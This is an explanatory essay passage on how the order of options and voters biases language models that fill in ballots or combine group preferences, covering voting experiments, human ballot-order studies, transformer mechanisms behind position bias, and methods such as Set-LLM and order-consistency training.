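A model can fill in a ballot for each person and have the ballots counted under a voting rule, instead of choosing for the whole group. The order of the people then has no effect if each ballot gets its own prompt and the rule is anonymous. The order of the options can still affect every ballot, as in the anchoring model of approval voting.

*LLM Voting* (Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024) was an early study that tested whether the order of a list changes how language models vote. In an online experiment, 180 university students had voted on how to spend 60,000 Swiss francs on projects in Zurich, with 24 proposals ranging from bike lanes to a music studio. GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 70B then each cast 180 ballots on the same proposals. In the test of order, the models saw three versions of the list and named five projects by number on each ballot.

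| Version | Project at the top | Its number | Project at the bottom | Its number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Planting workshops | 1 | Car-free Langstrasse | 24 |
| Reversed order | Car-free Langstrasse | 24 | Planting workshops | 1 |
| Reversed numbers | Planting workshops | 24 | Car-free Langstrasse | 1 |

The second version changes only each project's place in the list, and the third changes only its number. This helps separate the effects of place and number, which usually change together, as place and letter label do in tests on pairs.

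Llama 2's ranking of the 24 projects depended strongly on their order in the list. When the list was reversed, Kendall's τ between the old and new rankings was −0.2, which means that about 110 of the 276 pairs of projects kept their order and 166 switched. A random ranking would have kept about 138 on average. With reversed numbers, Llama 2's ranking changed less, and two of its top three projects stayed at the top.

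GPT-4 showed the opposite pattern. Reversing the order affected it less, but reversing the numbers moved some of its least popular projects towards the top. Voters chose projects by writing numbers such as "#5" on their ballots, and GPT-4 may have favoured certain numbers.

Chance probably doesn't explain such large changes. Yang and colleagues also varied the temperature while keeping the list the same, and each model's rankings at temperatures of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 correlated with one another at τ above 0.8. This shows that totals from 180 ballots were fairly stable when the list didn't change, although the comparison doesn't repeat the vote under identical settings.

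In both altered versions, the numbers run down from 24 to 1, and a model might respond to this unusual countdown. A fourth version, with the projects reversed and then renumbered from 1 to 24, would show whether it does.

### How the result changed without a primacy effect

Yang and colleagues found no significant correlation between a project's number and its final rank, though they had expected projects near the top of the list to do better. The correlations were 0.01, −0.09 and −0.02 for GPT-4's three versions, and −0.09, 0.19 and 0.33 for Llama 2's.

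A correlation of this kind only detects a steady trend down the list. Suppose a model votes on seven equally good projects and always approves the ones in places 1, 5 and 6. These places average 4, the middle of the list, so the correlation between place and success is zero. With the original list, projects 1, 5 and 6 win. When the list is reversed, the same places hold projects 7, 3 and 2, so every winner changes even though the correlation is still zero.

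The test could also easily have missed a moderate trend, because with 24 projects a correlation has to exceed about 0.40 in either direction to reach significance. Differences in the projects' appeal make an effect of place even harder to see. A more sensitive test would check whether each project received more votes in the version where it came earlier.

The models gave convincing reasons for their choices in every version, so someone who read a few ballots and their explanations would probably have found nothing wrong. The shift became visible only when Yang and colleagues added up the votes.

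The experiment can't show whether order would have affected people less than it affected the models. The students all saw the projects in the same order, which might have influenced their result too.

### Hundreds of simulated elections

A much larger simulation, *Generative AI voting* (2026), used more than 50,000 simulated voters in 363 elections, many of them variations on the same votes. In an earlier version with 306 elections, Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) simulated US presidential elections and a vote on local projects in the Swiss city of Aarau, varying the models, ballot formats, counting rules and descriptions of the voters.

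They varied the order of the options only while designing the prompts, listing the Aarau projects by number, by increasing cost, and by decreasing cost. In most cases the models selected the same projects. The exception they mention is Llama 3 8B, which selected about one more project per ballot when the list followed the project numbers. That is a sizeable difference, since even the fullest prompts produced ballots averaging only about four of the 33 projects.

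This is reassuring compared with the Zurich result, but the evidence is thin. Majumdar and colleagues don't say how many ballots changed or whether any change favoured projects in particular places. They also don't report whether the winners changed, and the Zurich vote shows why this matters. After the check, they listed the projects by number in every prompt, so the hundreds of elections that followed didn't test the effect of order. Any remaining bias would have affected all the ballots in the same direction.

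The choice of counting rule might limit the effect of order bias. Majumdar and colleagues found that the method of equal shares, which divides the budget equally among the voters and funds projects from their supporters' shares, was more stable than funding the most popular projects. Even with 80% of voters missing, it kept 84% of the winning projects. But when voters drop out at random, every project loses votes roughly in proportion, whereas a shared order bias keeps adding votes to the same few projects. They didn't test whether equal shares can withstand such a bias.

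### One list for a hundred ballots

Suppose 100 employees choose between a garden, a gym and a café for their office. Forty want the garden, 36 the gym and 24 the café. A model reads each person's wishes and fills in their ballot. On each ballot, it has a 6% chance of ignoring those wishes and ticking the first option listed. The table shows the average result.

| Order of the options | Garden | Gym | Café |
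|---|---|---|---|
| No order effect | 40 | 36 | 24 |
| Garden first on every ballot | 43.6 | 33.8 | 22.6 |
| Gym first on every ballot | 37.6 | 39.8 | 22.6 |
| Café first on every ballot | 37.6 | 33.8 | 28.6 |
| Shuffled separately for each ballot | 39.6 | 35.8 | 24.6 |

When every prompt lists the gym first, the model's mistakes all help the gym. It wins outright about 68% of the time, even though more than 96 of the 100 ballots are correct on average. When a program shuffles the list separately for each ballot, the model makes just as many mistakes, but they help all three options equally, and the gym wins outright only about 7% of the time.

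More voters make the contrast sharper, because random errors largely cancel in a large group while errors in the same direction add up. With 10,000 ballots and the same preferences, the gym almost certainly wins if it is always listed first, and the garden almost certainly wins if each ballot is shuffled separately.

A simple formula gives the size of lead that a shared bias can overturn. Let *g* be the leader's share of the vote, *h* the runner-up's share, and *b* the chance that the model ticks the first option regardless. If the runner-up comes first on every ballot, it overtakes the leader on average when

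*h*(1 − *b*) + *b* > *g*(1 − *b*),

which means that the lead, *g* − *h*, is less than *b*/(1 − *b*). With a 6% bias, any lead under about 6.4 percentage points is at risk.

Shuffling the list once and using that order for everyone doesn't solve the problem. In the 10,000-person vote, the gym would be listed first a third of the time, and whenever it was, it would almost certainly beat the more popular garden.

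The same thing could happen without a central organiser. If thousands of people ask the same chatbot how to vote and paste in the same official list, a small bias would push all their ballots in the same direction. If people used several models, the biases might partly cancel out, but only if the models favoured different places on the list.

### Order on real ballots

The order of names on a ballot also affects human voters, and some American states rotate the names so that no candidate comes first on every ballot. The rotation lets researchers compare how the same candidate does in different places on the list.

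Miller and Krosnick (1998), in *The Impact of Candidate Name Order on Election Outcomes*, studied 118 contests in three Ohio counties. Name order had a detectable effect in 48% of them, and nearly always helped the candidate listed first, by an average of about 2.5 percentage points. The effect was stronger when the ballot didn't show the candidates' parties, when the contest had received little publicity, and when no incumbent was running.

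California uses a randomly drawn alphabet to set the starting order of candidates in statewide contests, then rotates the names from district to district. Ho and Imai (2008), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment*, analysed these contests from 1978 to 2002. In general elections, they found that being listed first helped minor-party candidates but had no detectable effect on major-party candidates. In primaries, where voters can't use party labels to tell candidates apart, being listed first raised major-party candidates' vote shares by one to three percentage points and could double a minor-party candidate's share. The largest effects, about three percentage points, were in nonpartisan contests.

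Effects of this size can decide who takes office. In *On the Causes and Consequences of Ballot Order Effects*, Meredith and Salant (2013) found that first-listed candidates in California's city council and school board elections won four to five percentage points more often than they would have without an order effect. The advantage grew with the number of candidates.

The gym in the example gains 3.8 points from being listed first, slightly more than a candidate does in a nonpartisan Californian contest. The biases in the résumé tests are many times larger, but the options in those tests were hard for the models to tell apart, while many human voters know whom they want before they see the ballot.

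The human results suggest that order matters most when voters have little other information. If the same is true of models, a model should be less sensitive to order when it votes on behalf of someone whose preferences are described in detail. Yang and colleagues found that adding a description of each student's interests brought GPT-4's ballots closer to the students' own. Repeating the reversed-list test with and without these descriptions would show whether the descriptions also make the ballots less dependent on order.

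## Why models respond to position: evidence from their workings

Almost every model in these experiments is a transformer, a neural network that turns a prompt into an answer through a stack of layers. Two parts of that design carry information about order. A swap test can detect order effects but not explain them, so researchers can change these two parts to test whether they cause the effects.

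### How a transformer reads three ballots

A transformer represents each token of the prompt as a list of numbers. Every layer updates each token's numbers by mixing in those of other tokens, a step called attention. Most language models have a causal mask, which limits this mixing to the token itself and the tokens before it. They also have position encodings, which mark each token's position or the distance between tokens.

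Suppose a prompt lists the ballots of Ana, Ben and Carla, then ends with "Choose one". For simplicity, we treat each line as a single token.

| Line | Lines it can draw on |
|---|---|
| Ana's ballot | its own |
| Ben's ballot | Ana's and its own |
| Carla's ballot | Ana's, Ben's and its own |
| "Choose one" | all three ballots and its own |

Suppose a prompt lists votes from Ana, Ben and Carla, in that order, and the model begins its answer from the line after them. Ana and Ben both want Thai, but information from Ana's vote has more routes to that last line. It can get there directly, through Ben's vote, through Carla's, or through Ben's and then Carla's. Information from Ben's vote can get there directly or through Carla's, while information from Carla's can only get there directly.

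The next table comes from a toy model that ignores what the ballots contain. It shows how much each line contributes to the last line's final mixture. Under "equal attention", each line gives the same weight to every line it can draw on. Under "fading attention", the weight halves with each step back, as it might with a simple position encoding. In the bottom row, each line also keeps half of its old numbers in every layer and mixes only the rest.

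| Toy model | Ana | Ben | Carla | "Choose one" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal attention, one layer | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Equal attention, three layers | 72% | 20% | 6% | 2% |
| Fading attention, one layer | 7% | 13% | 27% | 53% |
| Fading attention, three layers | 32% | 28% | 24% | 15% |
| Fading attention, three layers, half kept | 13% | 17% | 24% | 45% |

Adding layers helps Ana because her ballot has the most indirect routes. Fading attention and keeping part of the old numbers both help Carla. A real model also responds to content and can learn to offset these tendencies, but its design doesn't guarantee that identical ballots have identical effects.

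### What favours the start and the end

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of the second row in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*. In a network made only of attention layers with a causal mask, the first token's share approaches 100% as the number of layers grows, whatever the text.

Early tokens have less influence when attention weakens with distance. If attention is multiplied by *e*^(−*m*) for each token of distance, the most influential token after *t* layers lies about *t*/(*e*^*m* − 1) tokens back. With 36 layers, that is about 340 tokens back when *m* is 0.1 and 55 when *m* is 0.5. Rotary position encoding (RoPE), which many current models use, weakens attention with distance much more gently.

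Wu and colleagues tested the theory on small networks that read eight labelled items and had to give the label of the one matching a query. The matching item was equally likely to be in any position during training, but the networks still did better when it came early. Adding layers strengthened this bias. Both kinds of position encoding weakened it, and the explicit distance penalty did so more than RoPE.

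In large models, tokens after the first also have some influence. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, attribute this to residual connections, which carry each token's old numbers past the attention step and add them to the result. The bottom row of the toy example imitates this. In the researchers' theory, the mask shifts influence towards the start with each layer, while stronger residual connections and encodings that favour nearby tokens shift it towards the end. Together, these three forces often produce a U-shaped profile, with the least influence in the middle.

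They compared these predictions with ten open models on 256-token passages, measuring how strongly the model's next word responded to a small change in each token. On average, turning the predicted profile into the measured one would mean moving influence by 9% of the passage's length, or about 23 tokens, compared with 62% for the theory without residual connections. When they rescaled the attention step in six of the models, the theory correctly predicted whether influence would move towards the start or the end in all 24 comparisons, which is causal evidence for the theory.

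These passages were ordinary text rather than ballots. A group prompt usually begins and ends with instructions, so people's entries fall between them, where differences in influence may be smaller than the ends of the U-shaped curve suggest.

### The neglected middle

Models use information near the beginning or end of a long prompt better than information in the middle, a related pattern that researchers call "lost in the middle." Herasimchyk and colleagues explain a U shape in influence, but they caution that they haven't shown that it causes the drop in performance.

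Studies of very long prompts have not consistently found that models neglect the middle. In *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025) suggest that the effect depends on the prompt's length relative to the model's context window, which is the most text it can take in at once. Models neglected the middle most when the prompt filled no more than half the window. In longer prompts, the advantage of the beginning faded while that of the end remained. Ten colleagues' ballots fill a tiny fraction of a modern window, so both ends of the prompt could have an advantage. A discussion long enough to nearly fill the window would mainly favour recent messages.

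Reading from left to right seems to produce the early advantage even in models that aren't transformers. In *Lost in the Middle*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) trained models to recall lists. A recurrent network, which reads one item at a time and updates a running memory, recalled the start of the list almost perfectly. T5, a transformer whose input has no causal mask, had no such advantage and was about equally likely to begin its recall anywhere in the list. The two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that reading direction caused the difference.

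In *Beyond Semantics* (Bajaj and colleagues, 2026), recall was weakest for material in the middle of the prompt, both in transformers and in state-space models, which use a running memory instead of attention. An attention mask therefore can't be the only cause of this weakness. In another test, the researchers repeated one token among random ones, so that meaning couldn't favour any position. Some models still favoured the tokens that had followed its early appearances, while others favoured those that had followed its late ones.

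### Training data and habits of reasoning

A model's design creates tendencies that training can strengthen or weaken. Wu and colleagues trained networks on data in which the matching item was always the first or last of the eight. Networks with position encodings then did well when the matching item was at either end and poorly when it was in the middle. Networks with a causal mask but no position encodings learned to favour only the beginning. The U shape didn't appear when the training data favoured no position. By contrast, Chowdhury (2026) argues in *Lost in the Middle at Birth* that models with a causal mask and residual connections have the U shape before any training.

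Evidence from search models also suggests that training data contributes to position bias. In *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In–or Learned from Data?*, Yu, Han and Park (2026) built training sets that put the relevant information in different parts of a document. They conclude that this placement is a major, controllable factor in which part the model favours. Their models find documents rather than write answers, but the result shows that a bias can change while the architecture stays the same.

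Stopping early, as many models did in the majority-label experiment, is a different kind of cause because it would favour early entries even in a network that gave every position equal influence.

A model doesn't need to write out its reasoning to favour early entries, though. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) placed the same piece of evidence first, fourth, seventh or tenth among neutral filler. In four models, the evidence moved the stated belief furthest when it came first. The effect was similar within pairs of models that differed only in whether they wrote out their reasoning, although in one pair it was barely distinguishable from zero. The effect was largest in a classifier that gives its probability without writing any text.

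The wording of the prompt also changes the size of the bias. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) tested Google's Gemma 4 under ten conditions and found that it reliably favoured early positions, but the effect was 0.17 in one condition and 0.88 in another, even though the network, its mask and its encodings stayed the same. If these are log-odds, like the order effect *b* in the formula for judges, the first of two equally good options would win 54% of the time in one condition and 71% in the other.

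### A model that cannot use the order

If the mask and the encodings make order matter, removing both should make it irrelevant. Egressy and Stühmer (2025), in *Set-LLM*, did this by changing existing models in four steps:

1. They removed the ordinary position encodings.
2. They removed the causal mask from the prompt, so its tokens could draw on later tokens as well as earlier ones.
3. They added new position numbers that start from the same value for every entry in a list.
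4. They stopped tokens in one entry from drawing on tokens in other entries of the same list.

After the first two steps, the model has no information about word order, so it can't distinguish "Thai, not Italian" from "Italian, not Thai". The third step restores the word order within each entry.

The fourth keeps the entries separate. Without it, the model would confuse "Ana loves Thai" and "Carla hates Italian" with "Ana hates Thai" and "Carla loves Italian". Both pairs have the same words in the same numbered positions, but the sensible choice of restaurant differs between them.

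To prove that order can't matter, let *X* be the table of numbers for all the tokens, and let *P* rearrange its rows to match a new order of the entries. For each layer, if it turns *X* into *Y*, it turns *PX* into *PY*, so each entry keeps the same numbers and only its row changes. The answer is computed from a weighted sum over all the rows, which is the same in any order.

Egressy and Stühmer also trained each of the intermediate designs for the task and tested it. The table shows the results for Google's small Gemma 2B on multiple-choice science questions, with the options in every possible order.

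| Design | Average accuracy | Questions right in every order |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 55.2% | 23.7% |
| No position encodings, causal mask kept | 35.7% | 14.8% |
| No causal mask in the prompt, encodings kept | 57.6% | 27.5% |
| Neither | 32.1% | 32.1% |
| Neither, with new position numbers | 51.3% | 51.3% |
| Set-LLM, with all four changes | 57.8% | 57.8% |

Either the mask or the encodings alone was enough to make the answers depend on order. The dependence disappeared only when both were gone.

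After some additional general training, Set-LLM reached 65.0% accuracy, while an ordinary model trained the same way averaged 56.3%. In tests of five models with up to 8 billion parameters on four sets of questions, Set-LLM had higher average accuracy than the ordinary design in 18 of 20 cases.

The method requires access to the model's weights and new training, which took one to four hours on one powerful chip for each model and set of questions. The tests also used 32-bit arithmetic, which is slower than the usual 16-bit kind but rounds more precisely. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different sums, and these differences build up over many layers.

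For the three colleagues, a prompt could mark the people as one set and the restaurants as another. The order within each set would then have no effect, but the model could still favour a name or miscount the votes. Because of the fourth change, if Carla wrote "whatever Ben wants", the model could connect her entry with Ben's only in the text after the list. Egressy and Stühmer tested the design on multiple-choice questions, not people's preferences, so how well it would combine votes is unknown.

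### Training an ordinary model to be consistent

Another approach keeps the architecture unchanged and trains the model to answer correctly in every order. In *Towards Order Fairness*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave small models eight versions of each question, with the documents or worked examples in the prompt shuffled. They used reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded answers more likely, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

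The method combines two comparisons. One compares an answer's reward with the average for the eight versions of its question, and the other compares that average with the average for the whole batch of questions. A setting *α* controls the balance:

*α*(question average − batch average) + (1 − *α*)(reward − question average).

Chu and colleagues set *α* to ½, which cancels out the question average and leaves ½(reward − batch average). The method as they ran it therefore gives no separate bonus for consistency, although they describe the comparison between questions as a reward for stability. It rewards correct answers, and a model that is right in all eight orders is also consistent. Their method reinforces the answers even when all eight are right, whereas GRPO, a widely used method, does not, because it compares answers only with others to the same question.

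The table shows results for Llama 3.2 3B. Consistency is the average share of the eight answers that match the most common one.

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Consistency before | Consistency after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentiment | 89.5% | 90.6% | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| Questions on documents (SQuAD) | 73.7% | 75.4% | 89.0% | 89.6% |
| Questions on search results | 58.7% | 62.5% | 81.2% | 84.7% |
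| Maths problems (GSM8K) | 22.9% | 23.2% | 56.8% | 58.5% |
| Maths problems (CM17K) | 15.1% | 15.2% | 70.5% | 70.6% |

The "before" scores come from models that had already received standard fine-tuning on each task. Most of the inconsistency remained after the new training. On GSM8K, fewer than five of the eight orders typically produced the most common answer. Across three models and five tasks, the largest gain in consistency was 3.5 points, and in one case consistency fell slightly. Without a baseline from repeated runs in the same order, it is unclear how much of the remaining inconsistency comes from order.

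A simpler method, training on all eight orders as ordinary examples, often raised consistency more but usually reduced accuracy. On the search-result questions, Llama's consistency rose to 86.5% while its accuracy fell to 56.3%. A model can become consistent by giving the same wrong answer every time. Adding an instruction to ignore the order of the text made almost no difference.

This kind of training needs questions with known answers. Votes with clear majorities would supply them, but many disputes and shared plans would not.

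### Asking during the evidence or afterwards

People who hear several arguments may be influenced more by the early or the late ones, depending on whether they revise their opinion after each argument or wait until the end. In *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans*, Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths found that this timing affected language models and people in opposite ways, and that position biases were stronger in newer models than in their predecessors.

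A group that asks a chatbot for a running recommendation after each colleague's message could therefore get a different bias than if it asked once at the end. A swap test on the finished list wouldn't reveal the bias in the running recommendations. The group also can't assume that the model errs in the same direction as a human chair would.

A model asked repeatedly has its own earlier answers in the prompt. *Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) studied how these answers influence later ones in 22 open models. The experiment fixed a model's answer to one question, such as whether chess is a sport, at "Yes" or "No", then measured how its answer to a different question about chess changed. Each fixed answer shifted the model's internal numbers along a particular direction. Removing that direction eliminated at least 83% of the first answer's effect on the second in every model.

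### Why similar models lean in opposite directions

The theory of masks and encodings doesn't explain which way a given model will lean. Other things being equal, a model with more layers should lean more towards the start of the prompt. But in the legal disputes, Qwen3-8B favoured the first party, while Qwen3-32B, which has the same basic design and more layers, favoured the second.

Extra weight on Ana's ballot always helps the restaurant she wants, but extra weight on the description of an option could help or hurt that option. If a model gives more weight to whatever comes first, putting a résumé first would help a strong candidate and hurt a weak one. This might explain why Yin and colleagues found that the favoured position depended on the candidates' quality. That is only a conjecture, and they distinguish preferences of this kind from the effects of attention and position encodings,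 which operate regardless of the text's content.

Further training could also reverse a lean. Armstrong moved models' internal numbers a fixed step along the direction that carried their earlier answer. In three base models, which had learned only to predict text, this pushed the next answer the opposite way on 0% to 21% of questions. The share was 14% to 49% in their instruction-tuned versions and 96% in a later version of one of them, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. Changing only the system prompt (the standing instruction before a conversation) could reverse the effect in that model.

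These experiments concern a model's earlier answers, not the order of people or options, but they show that models with the same architecture can respond to the same internal signal in opposite ways. A similar test could run the same set of swap tests on a base model, on its instruction-tuned versions and under several system prompts, to find the stage at which an LLM judge's favoured position changes.
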